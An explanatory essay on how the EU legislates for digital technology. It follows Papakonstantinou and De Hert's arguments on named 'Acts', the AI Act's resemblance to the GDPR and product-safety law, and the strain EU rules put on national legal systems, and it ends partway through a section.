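# Vagelis Papakonstantinou on how the EU makes law for AI and digital technology

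## Papakonstantinou's work, and why EU digital laws are now called Acts

Vagelis Papakonstantinou is a professor of law at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB). He studies how the European Union makes law for digital technology. He writes mostly with Paul De Hert, a professor in the same faculty who also teaches at Tilburg University. They have argued that EU digital laws now have popular names, that these laws copy the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, and that the EU imposes them on national legal systems with little regard for how well they fit. They have also argued that AI systems should have legal personality, which is the legal capacity to hold rights and duties, own property, sue and be sued.

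Papakonstantinou's chair is in personal data protection law, and he also works on cybersecurity and intellectual property. According to Harokopio University's *The Regulation of Digital Technologies in the EU*, a notice for a lecture in Greece, he heads VUB's Cyber and Data Security Lab and practises law through the firm MPlegal, which advises start-ups and technology companies. From 2016 to 2021 he was an alternate member of the Greek data protection authority, the kind of body that the GDPR requires to supervise such companies. He was then the data protection officer of New Democracy, a Greek political party, until 2024. Earlier he served two terms on the board of Greece's copyright organisation.

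Most of the ideas first appeared on the European Law Blog. In November 2020, Papakonstantinou and De Hert criticised the European Parliament for refusing legal personality to AI. Papakonstantinou's post on the naming of EU laws followed in January 2021. According to LSTS, the VUB research group on law, science, technology and society, the European Commission's drafts of the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act prompted that post. Two joint posts, in April and July 2021, added the observations that EU digital laws copy the GDPR and disregard national law. Papakonstantinou and De Hert developed the three observations at length in *The Regulation of Digital Technologies in the EU*, an article published in the journal *Technology and Regulation* in May 2022. Routledge published their book of the same title in 2024, which gives each observation its own part and adds a fourth part on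 a "new paradigm" for EU law. The 2022 article discusses the draft AI Act, which differs in places from the law that the EU adopted in 2024.

### Regulations, directives, the GDPR and the AI Act

The EU has two main instruments for general legislation, both defined in Article 288 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. A regulation is binding in its entirety and applies directly in every member state. A directive binds each member state to a result but lets the state choose how to achieve it, usually through a national statute. *How to read EU legislation?*, a student guide by Krommendijk and Zuiderveen Borgesius, illustrates the difference with the EU's rules on internet cookies. Those rules are in a directive, so a practising lawyer in the Netherlands looks them up in the Dutch Telecommunications Act.

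The GDPR is a regulation adopted in 2016. The *controller* decides why and how to process personal data, a *processor* handles the data on the controller's behalf, and the *data subject* is the person the data concern. If a hospital stores patient records with a cloud company, the hospital is the controller, the company is the processor and the patient is the data subject. Under the GDPR's general principles, controllers must process data fairly and lawfully, for a specified purpose, and collect no more than that purpose requires. Data subjects have rights, including the right to see their data and to have errors corrected. The GDPR also imposes duties concerning impact assessments, the reporting of data breaches and the export of data outside the EU. An independent authority in each member state supervises compliance, hears complaints and can impose fines. Papakonstantinou and De Hert trace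 this scheme through the EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995 back to a 1970 statute of the German state of Hesse.

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, and the Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the national governments, adopted it in June 2024. It regulates AI systems according to the risk their use poses. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring. Most of its duties concern "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to sift job applicants or banks use to judge creditworthiness. Whoever supplies such a system must manage its risks, check the quality of its training data, document it, make human oversight possible and check that it meets the Act's requirements before it goes on sale. Chatbots and some other systems carry a lighter disclosure duty, and a separate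 chapter covers general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. The Act binds *providers*, who develop a system or market it under their own name, even if they are based outside the EU, and *deployers*, who use one professionally. Importers and distributors have smaller duties.

### What counts as act-ification

An EU law traditionally has a number and a long description for a title. Over the past few years the Commission has been adding a popular name in brackets at the end, usually containing the word "Act". Papakonstantinou calls this *act-ification*.

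Papakonstantinou and De Hert count a law only if its name appears in its official title. The Data Governance Act of 2022, on the sharing of data, qualifies because its title ends with that name in brackets. The NIS Directive of 2016, on the security of network and information systems, does not qualify because the name is missing from its title, although the Commission and practitioners use it. A short, plain description in the title is not enough either. In an earlier blog post, they had counted a draft regulation on cross-border health threats and a draft directive on critical infrastructure, but they withdraw both in the article because neither had a bracketed name. The AI Act qualifies both as a draft and in its final form.

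Strictly speaking, this test identifies named laws rather than "Acts". The GDPR passes it, as do the e-commerce Directive of 2000 and the ePrivacy Directive of 2002. The authors treat the two directives as rare forerunners. They consider it new that naming has become routine in digital law since about 2020, and that the Commission chose "Act" when it could have followed the GDPR and written "Regulation".

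They also noticed that regulations were getting names while directives were not. In April 2016 the EU adopted the GDPR together with a directive on data processing by the police, and only the GDPR has a name in its title. They suggest that EU lawmakers may see only regulations as real laws. The pattern has since weakened. In *"Acts" and "Laws" of the European Union* (2024), Svobodová lists two proposed directives with names in their titles, the AI Liability Directive and the Soil Monitoring Law.

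The practice goes against the EU's own drafting advice in the *Joint Practical Guide*, written by the legal services of the Parliament, the Council and the Commission. Guideline 8.4 describes short titles as less useful in a system that already numbers its laws, and as a risk to "accuracy and coherence". It advises drafters to use one only where it "significantly aids the reader's understanding". Guideline 8.5 advises against adding a short title when a law is adopted, because this makes the full title more cumbersome and leaves unclear whether later texts should use the short one. Drafters may instead introduce a short name in brackets in the body of a later law that refers to the first, as they would any abbreviation.

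Papakonstantinou and De Hert answer that the United States numbers its federal laws and also gives them short titles. EU titles are already cumbersome because they must list the institutions that adopted the law and any earlier laws it amends. They consider the placement of the short name trivial compared with the gain in understanding, a gain that the Guide's drafters concede. They also point out that the Guide's example of a short title that has come into use, the "Single CMO Regulation" on agricultural markets, breaks the Guide's own rule because the regulation's full title includes that name.

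Their complaint that the Guide offers no justification is too strong, because guidelines 8.4 and 8.5 do give reasons, though thin ones. The disagreement is also narrower than whether to use names at all. Guideline 8.4 accepts a name when it helps the reader a good deal, but guideline 8.5 discourages fixing it in the title from the start.

### The case for names

The positive argument starts from the choice between directives and regulations. Digital technology affects trade across the internal market, so the EU has the power to regulate it. For two decades it did so by directive: on personal data, databases, e-commerce, ePrivacy and cybersecurity. Since the GDPR the Commission has preferred regulations, because it foresaw that directives would leave national rules uneven. (The switch is not complete. The draft successor to the NIS Directive was again a directive, as the authors acknowledge.)

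This changes which law citizens need to know. Under the 1995 directive, Europeans knew data protection through their national statutes, and few had reason to know the EU text behind them. Now they rely on the EU text itself, the GDPR. According to *On the Comprehensibility of EU Legislation*, member states used to explain EU rules to their nationals when turning them into national law, but that arrangement is out of date.

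People can invoke a law only if they know it exists and can refer to it. Only specialists recognize "Regulation 2016/679", but "GDPR" is easy to remember. The authors therefore conclude that a law governing large parts of everyday life should have a memorable name. They do not extend this to technical rules for a closed circle of firms, which can have any label.

They prefer "Act" to "Regulation" because the public then doesn't need to know the difference between a regulation and a directive, and to "Law" because the Treaties already contain the phrase "legislative acts". They also expect public debate about the main digital laws to move from the national to the European level once those laws apply directly and have common names. Their modest practical proposal is that the institutions rewrite the *Joint Practical Guide* to accommodate the practice.

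### Is it only digital law?

Papakonstantinou and De Hert think act-ification is most likely limited to digital technology, though they do not claim to know every field of EU law. They point to recent laws on personal pensions, consumer protection and electricity networks that would have suited a popular name but did not get one.

Official titles since then give a mixed picture.

| Common name | Number | Popular name in the adopted title? | Field |
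|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Act | 2019/881 | Yes | Digital |
| Data Governance Act | 2022/868 | Yes | Digital |
| AI Act | 2024/1689 | Yes | Digital |
| European Climate Law | 2021/1119 | Yes, as "Law" | Climate |
| Critical Raw Materials Act | 2024/1252 | No | Industry |
| Net-Zero Industry Act | 2024/1735 | No | Industry, climate |
| Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act | 2024/2747 | Yes | Internal market |

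Two apparent counterexamples fail the authors' test. News reports call the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1252* (2024) the Critical Raw Materials Act, but that name is not in its title. The name "Net-Zero Industry Act" appears in the title of the legislative file, the European Parliament's *Framework of measures for strengthening Europe's net-zero technology products manufacturing ecosystem*, and in the Commission's proposal. It is not in the title of the adopted regulation, which appears in full in a later correction notice, the Council of the European Union's *Legislative acts and other instruments* (2025).

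Other counterexamples are valid. The *European Climate Law* (2021) has its name in the title, and the authors mention its draft as an example of "Law" in place of "Act". The Animal Health Law of 2016 is older than any of the digital Acts. The clearest counterexample, the *Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act* (2024), dates from after the article. It has "Act" in its official title but deals with supply in a crisis and is not a digital law. Europalov, a Norwegian service that follows EU legislation, records that the Commission had proposed a "Single Market emergency instrument" and that the new name came out of the negotiations with the Parliament.

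So the claim is generally true but has exceptions. Of the eleven adopted or proposed Acts that Svobodová lists, most belong to the Commission's programme for "a Europe fit for the digital age". Heinemann (2022), in *Act*, a linguistic study of EU short titles, notes that the Commission's department for communications networks and technology drafted all five of the digital "Act" proposals of 2020 to 2022, while the climate department wrote the Climate Law. She thinks the technology department was probably following the example of its own Cybersecurity Act, drafted in 2017. If so, what Papakonstantinou and De Hert read as a deliberate policy of the EU legislator is partly one department's house style.

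### Do the names inform the public?

The authors cite only one piece of data on public awareness, a 2019 Eurobarometer survey in which more than two thirds of Europeans had heard of the GDPR. This is weak support because the survey covers a single, exceptional law, which brought large fines and a flood of consent notices. Nobody has compared the GDPR with an equally prominent law that lacks an official name. The GDPR is also called a "Regulation", so its fame is hardly evidence for using the word "Act".

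A popular name can also spread without being in the official title, as the NIS Directive and the Critical Raw Materials Act show. Křepelka (2022), in *Several Acts and One Law*, agrees with Papakonstantinou that short names help the public become familiar with EU rules, but observes that such names emerge on their own when lawmakers do not supply them. Official naming adds uniformity, which is a smaller benefit than awareness. Sometimes it adds hardly anything. Heinemann points out, for example, that "Data Governance Act" is barely shorter than the description it follows, "on European data governance".

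Translation is a bigger difficulty. The EU legislates in 24 languages, and many have no good equivalent of "act", a word the authors say denotes a law to any European. In the tables that Heinemann compiled, nine language versions of the Cybersecurity Act, including the French, Italian and Spanish, use their ordinary word for "regulation". Across the five digital proposals, the French translators used three different nouns: *acte*, *législation* and *règlement*. Czech and Slovak have *akt*, which Svobodová describes as a neutral term that does not mean a statute. The adopted AI Act is a *Verordnung* in German and a *règlement* in French, the standard terms for an EU regulation, so people who read the official text in those languages get none of the supposed advantage of "Act". According to Heinemann, an interinstitutional working group of EU lawyer-linguists, the specialists who check that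 the language versions agree, opposes the word for this reason. The group would prefer short titles to use "regulation" or "directive".

In English, "Act" also hides whether a law is a regulation or a directive, which Krommendijk and Zuiderveen Borgesius object to. Papakonstantinou and De Hert consider this a merit because citizens need not concern themselves with the distinction. But it matters to anyone who wants to use the law, because with a directive the rule to cite in court is normally the national one. The name would make the distinction clear if "Act" always meant a regulation, but the Treaties do not guarantee this, since a directive can also be a "legislative act".

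### "Law", "Act" and the idea of a European state

Many countries call their parliaments' statutes "Acts" or "Laws". The EU's Constitutional Treaty of 2004 would have renamed regulations "European laws" and directives "European framework laws", but French and Dutch voters rejected it in 2005. When the member states negotiated its replacement, the Lisbon Treaty, they agreed to drop "law" and "framework law" along with "Constitution", and to keep "regulation" and "directive". Svobodová therefore asks whether the new short titles are a way to "federalise" the EU, to make it more like a state, without amending the Treaties.

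Her answer is no, or only as a side effect. She thinks the main aim is to set standards for the rest of the world. Many of these laws bind companies outside the EU; the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act apply wherever the provider is established. Ursula von der Leyen, as candidate for Commission president in 2019, wanted Europe to lead the transition to "a new digital world". Svobodová mentions a counterexample, the Interoperable Europe Act, which concerns only public bodies within the Union. The evidence is also mostly about what the laws do rather than what they are called. The GDPR applies to companies abroad too but is not called an Act, so reach alone cannot explain the choice of name.

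The drafting history that Heinemann reconstructs suggests accident as much as strategy. "Animal Health Law" was a working label in Commission papers for years. It became part of the title in April 2015, when Latvia, then chairing the Council, offered it as a compromise between two rival titles. Officials took more care with the Climate Law. Before its adoption, the lawyer-linguists had every language section check its equivalent of "law" against the terms used in the failed Constitutional Treaty, and several, including the Spanish and Italian, replaced the word the Commission had proposed. This is some evidence that officials knew the word was sensitive, but not that they were pursuing a federal plan.

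Both Czech scholars want much more than a new edition of the drafting guide. Svobodová wants the member states to reconsider the terms "European laws" and "European framework laws" and write them into the Treaties, and Křepelka also argues for reviving them. These terms would at least distinguish the two kinds of law, which "Act" does not, but every member state must agree to any amendment of the Treaties. The lawyer-linguists would prefer to give important laws a short name ending in "Regulation" or "Directive", which would need no amendment. The GDPR, the authors' best example of a name that the public has learned, already follows that model.

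## Whether the AI Act copies the EU's data protection law

Papakonstantinou and De Hert think the EU's new digital laws follow the GDPR in structure as well as in having memorable names. In their view, each law defines a set of actors, lays down principles and duties for them, and creates authorities to supervise the result. They call this copying of structure *GDPR mimesis* (mimesis means imitation) and count the AI Act as an example.

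### The three-part test

Papakonstantinou and De Hert distinguish three kinds of mimesis, or imitation. *Definitional* mimesis means that a law creates its own roles on the GDPR's pattern. One party makes the decisions (the controller in the GDPR), others passively bear the effects (the data subjects), intermediaries may stand between them (the processors), and a single defined activity links them all (the processing of data). *Substantive* mimesis means that the law's principles and specific rules resemble the GDPR's, and *institutional* mimesis means that the law sets up a new system of authorities to enforce it.

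The authors count a law as mimesis of the GDPR only if it shows all three features, because many unrelated laws also define terms or create an agency.

Their clearest case is the Data Governance Act. It defines "data holders", "data users" and "data sharing", sets principles for companies that broker data, controls data exports from the EU, and requires national authorities and a European Data Innovation Board.

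However, the authors do not apply the test consistently. Their April 2021 European Law Blog post, *Post GDPR EU laws and their GDPR mimesis*, paired the data holder with the GDPR's data subject and the data user with the controller. Their 2022 article swapped the pairs without explanation. If the same roles can match in either direction, the definitional part of the test rules out very little. Impact assessments also changed category, from something akin to institutional mimesis in the post to part of the GDPR's substantive law in the article.

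### The draft AI Act

Papakonstantinou and De Hert identify the "provider" of an AI system as the decision-maker in the Commission's April 2021 draft. They treat importers, distributors and authorised representatives as the intermediaries, and "users" as the passive recipients.

As examples of substantive mimesis, they list an exemption for private use, declarations of conformity and codes of conduct (which they compare with the GDPR's certification schemes), a register of AI systems, and a duty on companies outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it. They give most weight to accountability, the principle that a company must be able to show that it complies. The institutional mimesis consists of national supervisory authorities, coordinated by a European AI Board.

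The comparison with the GDPR is weakest on the "user", which the draft AI Act defined as a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for private purposes. If a bank bought software to score loan applicants, the bank was the user and the applicant had no role in the text. Under the GDPR the bank would be the controller, because it decides why and how to process the applicant's data. The authors cite the private-use exemption as a borrowing from the GDPR, but it is part of the definition of "user" and shows that users were mostly organisations.

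The authors admit in a footnote that the draft AI Act gave users no rights, which they call a notable difference from the GDPR. The difference is more serious than they suggest, because the draft had no counterpart to the data subject and so failed the definitional part of their test. It was therefore not a case of GDPR mimesis by their own rule.

### The contrast with the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act regulates online intermediaries such as social networks and marketplaces, and the Digital Markets Act regulates the largest platforms. According to the European Law Blog post, both are counterexamples because they contain "not a trace" of the data protection scheme.

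By 2022 the authors had found a trace of imitation in the draft Digital Services Act, which gave each member state a Digital Services Coordinator and created a European board for them. They accept this as institutional mimesis and therefore call the imitation partial. But if a law must show all three parts to count as imitation, it cannot count partially. Treating imitation as a matter of degree would fit their evidence better, and the AI Act would then count to some extent.

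Papakonstantinou and De Hert explain the difference by the laws' history and purpose. The Digital Services Act builds on the e-commerce Directive of 2000, so its drafters kept that directive's concepts and turned to the GDPR only for the enforcement system that the directive lacked. The two platform laws also regulate a market in services, while the Data Governance Act and the AI Act mainly protect individuals, as the GDPR does. As evidence, they note that only three of the draft AI Act's 85 articles supported innovation.

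The explanation from purpose is doubtful, because the authors themselves say that the platform laws protect consumers, who are individuals too, and their 2021 post describes the Data Governance Act as a way to make more data available. The explanation from history is more convincing, but it creates a problem for their reading of the AI Act, because the Act has predecessors of its own.

### The AI Act as product-safety law

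Those predecessors are the EU's rules for goods such as toys, lifts and machinery. Since 2008 such laws have shared a template, the New Legislative Framework. The manufacturer checks the product against the law's requirements, keeps technical documentation, signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark. Importers and distributors have smaller duties, and national market surveillance authorities can take dangerous products off the market. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems follow the same sequence and use much of the same vocabulary.

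Papakonstantinou and De Hert answer this reading in a footnote. They accept that the Act outwardly resembles product-safety law, as the Commission acknowledged when it proposed the Act. But they argue that three of its features reflect the GDPR's rights-based approach and are missing from product-safety law: accountability, a duty on authorities to be impartial and objective, and the AI Board. Product-safety law has only a Union Product Compliance Network, which they say is nothing like the Board.

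The first two points are weak. The 2008 template already requires manufacturers to give authorities, on request, the documents that demonstrate conformity, and the draft article cited for accountability required much the same of AI providers. The EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation already required authorities to act independently and impartially.

The point about the Board is better, though the similarity is more in form than in power. De Hert and Hajduk (2024) write in *EU cross-regime enforcement, redundancy and interdependence* that the new EU boards mimic the European Data Protection Board but lack its unique powers. The European Data Protection Board brings together the national data protection authorities and can settle disputes between them with a binding decision, while the AI Board advises and coordinates.

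The final text of the AI Act makes the comparison easier.

| Feature | The authors' reading of the draft | Final AI Act | Closest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Decision-maker, like the controller | Develops a system or markets it under its own name | Manufacturer in product-safety law |
| User, now "deployer" | Passive recipient, like the data subject | Uses a system professionally | Often the controller itself |
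| EU representative | Taken from the GDPR | Compulsory for non-EU providers of high-risk systems | Both the GDPR and product-safety law |
| Registration | Taken from the GDPR | EU database of high-risk systems | Data protection law before the GDPR |
| National authorities | Like data protection authorities | At least one notifying authority and one market surveillance authority | Product-safety law |
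| AI Board | Like the European Data Protection Board | One representative per member state, advisory role | The GDPR in form, but without the powers |

Registration is an odd item for the authors to list, because the GDPR abolished the 1995 directive's requirement that companies notify authorities of their data processing. The authors point this out themselves when they discuss the Data Governance Act.

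The final Act moved closer to the GDPR by giving people affected by AI systems two rights and making some deployers assess the systems' effect on fundamental rights. Its structure is still that of product-safety law, and the 2019 market surveillance regulation applies to AI systems. De Hert himself, writing with Hajduk, places the Act "in the vein of product safety laws". The Act therefore borrows from data protection law but does not copy it in the sense the three-part test requires.

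### The case against copying

The authors consider the GDPR a success but still object to mimesis, first because of the complexity it creates. The same firm might be a controller or processor under the GDPR, a data holder under the Data Governance Act and a "developer" under the AI Act. ("Developer" comes from an earlier European Parliament proposal; the term in the Commission's draft was "provider".) Duties can also overlap, as the security rules in data protection law and cybersecurity law already do. Each new law also brings more state agencies.

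A company that builds a tool for sifting job applications and uses it on its own applicants is a provider and a deployer under the AI Act and a controller under the GDPR. These overlapping roles are a real problem, but it isn't clear that copying is the cause, since any two laws that regulate the same company will give it two roles. The confusion also comes partly from the new names. If the AI Act had reused the word "controller", lawyers would have fewer terms to keep track of. De Hert later made the point more precisely in *Post-GDPR lawmaking in the Digital Data Society* (2023), a chapter subtitled "mimesis without integration", where he argues that new laws should fit carefully into the GDPR's existing framework.

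The authors' other main objection is that a new law will disappoint Europeans if it creates an agency that looks like the GDPR's but has weaker powers. The GDPR has taught them that a state agency will hear their complaints and can fine offenders. The European Law Blog post gives the example of the European Data Innovation Board, which is only an expert group although its name recalls the European Data Protection Board.

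The AI Act only partly follows the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. Its maximum fine is higher, at 7% of a company's worldwide turnover for banned practices, compared with 4% under the GDPR. Its complaints procedure is weaker. Article 85 lets anyone complain to a market surveillance authority, which must take the complaint into account in its work. Under the GDPR, the data protection authority must also tell complainants about the progress and outcome of their case, and they can go to court if it does not respond.

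### Is AI the wrong kind of subject for such a law?

In October 2020, before the Commission published its draft, the European Parliament asked for a regulation on the ethics of AI and attached its own text. Papakonstantinou and De Hert (2020) raised a more fundamental objection to this text, calling it the GDPR in disguise. It had a "developer" in place of the GDPR's controller, a "deployer" in place of its processor, similar principles, and an independent supervisory authority in each member state.

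They argued that data protection is a definite human right, which needs legislation to make it effective, while AI is a "way of thinking and doing business" that will become part of everything from private routines to factories and government. In their view, nobody can foresee AI's reach well enough to cover it in one law. They proposed legal personality for AI systems instead, so that each field of law could work out its own answers.

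Papakonstantinou repeated the point in a Danish interview, Boye's *EU forsøger at gentage GDPR-modellen for AI* (February 2021). He said that the GDPR covers every sector but always concerns personal data, whereas AI has many functions. He added that the GDPR's roles work well when the controller is a local employer or bank, but much less well when it is Facebook. Few people can take on such a company, as the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems did. Papakonstantinou accepted that his own approach would produce different laws across the EU.

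The contrast between the two subjects is less sharp than he suggests. Processing personal data is also a general activity found in every sector, and the GDPR regulates it without listing its uses. Most of the AI Act's duties apply only to a list of high-risk uses, not to everything that AI does.

Later events support the warning about foresight, however. The 2021 draft had no chapter on general-purpose models, and lawmakers had to add one during the negotiations. Two years after adopting the Act, they amended it through the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Among other changes, they banned AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without consent, citing the spread of such systems since 2024 as a reason. Lawmakers can amend the Act's list of uses to deal with such surprises, but only after they happen.

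These criticisms from 2020 to 2022 concern proposals, so Papakonstantinou was not judging the law now in force.

### How the two laws fit together

Article 2(7) of the AI Act provides that EU data protection law applies to personal data processed in connection with the Act, and that the Act does not affect the GDPR, apart from two exceptions. One lets developers reuse personal data in regulatory sandboxes (supervised test environments) for certain projects in the public interest, and the other concerns bias.

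A bank that wants to test whether its credit-scoring system treats ethnic minorities unfairly may need to know applicants' ethnic origin, a sensitive category of data that the GDPR normally forbids it to process. The GDPR makes an exception where EU law allows the processing for reasons of substantial public interest. Article 10(5) of the AI Act originally allowed it on this basis, but only for providers of high-risk systems.

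In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council of the EU replaced it with a wider Article 4a, which also covers deployers, like the bank, and other AI systems and models. An organisation may rely on this article only if it cannot correct the bias with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. It must also secure the data, keep them from other parties, delete them once it has corrected the bias, and record why it needed them.

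Both laws also require impact assessments. The GDPR requires one before data processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. Article 27 of the AI Act requires a *fundamental rights impact assessment* from public bodies and some private deployers of high-risk systems, including banks that score creditworthiness. Such a bank may therefore have to write both. Since the 2026 amendment, it can refer to the relevant parts of its data protection assessment in the fundamental rights assessment, or copy them into it.

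Article 86 is more useful to the rejected loan applicant. It gives people a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in a decision if the decision seriously affects them and the deployer based it on the output of a listed high-risk system. Unlike the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, which apply when no human is meaningfully involved, Article 86 can also apply when a bank employee makes the final decision. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

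So the AI Act mostly adds to the GDPR here rather than duplicating it. Smuha (2024) takes a similar view in *The Paramountcy of Data Protection Law in the Age of AI (Acts)*. She argues that data protection law grounds the AI Act, complements it and provides a standard for criticising it, and that data protection law remains paramount for holding providers and deployers to account. She sees the close connection between the two laws as a source of protection, whereas Papakonstantinou and De Hert saw the AI Act's resemblance to the GDPR as a failure of imagination.

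### Two sets of authorities

Even if the rules are compatible, two authorities may have to apply them to the same case. In *AI Act and GDPR* (2023), Hajduk examined the Parliament's version of the Act and warned of conflicting interpretations and double punishment. He doubted that a clause preserving the GDPR would prevent this. For example, the conditions for using sensitive data to correct bias require judgement, and it was unclear which authority would decide whether they were met.

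A year later he and De Hert made a more optimistic argument. De Hert and Hajduk accept that overlap creates uncertainty but think it can also improve enforcement. They borrow two ideas from the legal scholar Colin Scott. *Redundancy* means that if one regulator fails to act, another can step in. *Interdependence* means that regulators need each other's information and expertise, and so have to explain themselves to one another. Data protection authorities lack the resources to pursue every case, so other regulators could take some on.

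The final AI Act requires some of the cooperation this would need. Market surveillance authorities must work with the bodies that protect fundamental rights and notify them of serious incidents involving those rights. For certain high-risk systems used in policing, border control and justice, the Act points to data protection authorities as the market surveillance authorities.

For cases the legislation does not settle, de Hert and Hajduk look to a 2023 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice in a dispute between Meta and Germany's competition authority. The court held that a competition authority may assess compliance with the GDPR when its case requires it. The competition authority must follow any existing decision by the data protection authority and consult that authority when in doubt. If it gets no reply within a reasonable time, it may proceed. De Hert and Hajduk see this as a model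 for other regulators.

They admit that nothing guarantees better protection, and that better-funded data protection authorities might be an alternative. Part of their argument is that the EU has already chosen overlapping authorities, so it should make them work. De Hert's tone has still changed markedly since 2022, when he and Papakonstantinou complained about the "inflation" of state agencies.

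### What the Digital Omnibus changes

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to simplify much of this legislation in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The part on the AI Act took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). This is the regulation that widened the rule on bias and allowed cross-references between impact assessments. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), it also moved the deadlines for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028 and expanded the enforcement role of the Commission's AI Office.

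Another of its changes strengthens the case for reading the Act as product-safety law. By August 2027 the Commission must identify where product laws already protect people at least as well as the AI Act does, and limit the Act's requirements there. Lawmakers thus treat the Act and the product laws as partly interchangeable. They made no such arrangement for the GDPR, which still applies in full alongside the Act, apart from the exceptions in Article 2(7).

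The part that would amend the GDPR is not yet law. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that they rejected the Commission's narrower definition of personal data, under which data that could identify someone would not always have counted as personal. They did support new rules on using personal data, including sensitive data, to train AI models. Negotiations with the European Parliament could not begin until it had agreed its own position. In mid-November, *Digitaler Omnibus*, on the German news site netzpolitik.org, still described the GDPR changes as planned.

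The same proposal would repeal the Data Governance Act, according to the title of the Council of the EU's *Presidency revised compromise text* (2026). The Commission wants to move the Data Governance Act's main rules into the Data Act. The EU would then have one fewer set of overlapping rules, and Papakonstantinou and De Hert's clearest example of GDPR mimesis would no longer be a separate law.

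## How EU digital laws disrupt national legal systems

The roles and authorities that EU digital laws create have to work inside 27 national legal systems, each with its own courts, agencies and vocabulary. Papakonstantinou and De Hert think the EU gives this too little thought. They use the terms *EU law brutality* and *regulatory brutality* for regulating technology with "almost complete disregard" for national legal systems. In their view, the EU places new terms, procedures, principles and authorities on top of a working system without much concern for whether they fit. They use "brutal" figuratively, taking a dictionary sense of the word, direct and indifferent to someone's feelings, and applying it to how the EU treats legal systems.

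A new EU law can fit poorly into a national legal system in several ways. It may define a word, such as "data", that national law has already defined. Its procedure for investigating an infringement may contradict the national one. It may require an independent agency that has no natural place in the country's administration, or one that the country cannot afford to staff properly.

### What the authors do not allege

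The authors object to the content of these laws but accept that the EU adopts them properly. National governments vote on them in the Council, and the laws comply with *subsidiarity*, the principle that the EU may act outside its exclusive powers only where member states cannot achieve the aim well enough themselves. In its AI Act proposal, for example, the Commission argued that states could not regulate AI effectively alone, because AI systems may rely on large, varied datasets and circulate throughout the internal market.

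Brutality also differs from *primacy*, the rule that national courts must set aside national law that conflicts with EU law. The EU's Court of Justice has developed this rule in its case law since 1964. The authors say primacy always involves some brutality because one rule overrides another. But primacy requires two conflicting rules, and they think there is usually no national rule to override in digital matters.

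*Maximum harmonisation* means that an EU law leaves states no freedom to adopt different or stricter rules on the same subject. The authors focus instead on how EU rules interact with the courts, agencies and procedures a state already has, so even an EU law that sets only minimum standards can be brutal in their sense.

### The argument step by step

The argument has five steps:

1. Digital technology is mostly a market matter, so it falls within the EU's powers, except where state security is at stake.
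2. Member states have little or no law of their own on it, or only law too recent to have taken root.
3. The EU therefore writes the rules from scratch.
4. It writes them as regulations, which apply directly and leave no room for adaptation.
5. National systems therefore have to bend to make space for them.

The authors contrast this with the Data Protection Directive of 1995. When the EU adopted it, only Italy and Greece lacked a data protection law, so the EU could combine approaches the other states had developed. The GDPR then introduced rights and duties that the authors say were unknown to national law, such as the right to move one's data between services. They use this history to answer the objection that the new digital laws concern only governments and lawyers. They reply that this may be true when the EU adopts a law, but data protection shows that EU regulation of a field can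 start gently and become brutal later.

The argument is weakest where it attributes brutality mainly to the direct application of regulations. Two of the authors' main examples are directives, which do not apply directly. The NIS Directive of 2016 made every state set up a cybersecurity authority and emergency response teams, and another directive created a new property right in databases. If directives can be brutal too, direct application cannot be the main cause.

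Directives did not always leave much room to adapt either. According to Peers (2014), the Court of Justice found three states in breach of the 1995 directive's requirement that data protection authorities be independent. Germany had made its authorities too accountable to parliament, Austria's authority was formally part of the civil service, and Hungary had cut short its supervisor's term of office. The authors cite independent agencies as a recurring problem for member states, but the 1995 directive was already strict about them.

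### Belgium's data protection authority and the new AI authorities

Belgium is the most concrete example given. Before the GDPR, it enforced data protection through criminal penalties and civil lawsuits, and its data protection authority had no coercive powers. The GDPR required the authority to investigate and impose fines itself, which was new to the country.

In *Pour une Autorité de protection des données indépendante et forte*, a newspaper article that De Hert co-signed, Degrave, Dehousse and colleagues (2022) complained that under the new arrangement Belgian policymakers kept controlling the data protection authority, bypassing it and ignoring its recommendations. A few months later, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2022) told Belgium's leaders in a letter that planned legislation might harm the authority's stability and independence.

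These disputes support the claim that the institution fitted badly. They also show that Belgian politicians had more room for manoeuvre than the authors suggest when they write that the newcomer is not allowed to "budge even an inch". De Hert sided with the EU's model in that dispute. A bad fit is therefore not enough to condemn an EU rule, because the national habit it disturbs may be what needs to change.

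The AI Act was still a draft, so the authors could only predict the problems it would cause. A country that lets only certain bodies conduct investigations would have to revisit the rules for all of them to give an AI authority such powers. The authority's employees may have trouble getting paid and insured, or dealing with civil servants, if their place in the public administration is unclear. Confusion between the roles of courts and agencies could delay cases for the people the Act is meant to protect.

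The authors concede that these problems lie at the edge of the legislation. The problems are still plausible. Van Cleynenbreugel (2023), in *Independent administrative authorities and the sectoral ‘Europeanisation’ of national administrative law*, notes that the concept of an independent authority is controversial among administrative lawyers. But the draft Act let each state either establish a new authority or designate an existing one, so a state that foresaw these difficulties could avoid many of them.

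### Policy goals and consistent doctrine

The authors explain why the collision happens using legal scholar Roger Brownsword's *Law Disrupted, Law Re-Imagined, Law Re-Invented* (2019), which describes different ways lawyers and lawmakers respond to new technology. *Coherentists* care about the consistency of legal doctrine and ask how it applies to the new technology. *Regulatory-instrumentalists* treat rules as tools for policy goals and judge them by whether they work. With online shopping, for example, a coherentist asks whether a click counts as agreement under ordinary contract law, while a regulatory-instrumentalist asks which rule would best protect shoppers and is willing to write a new one.

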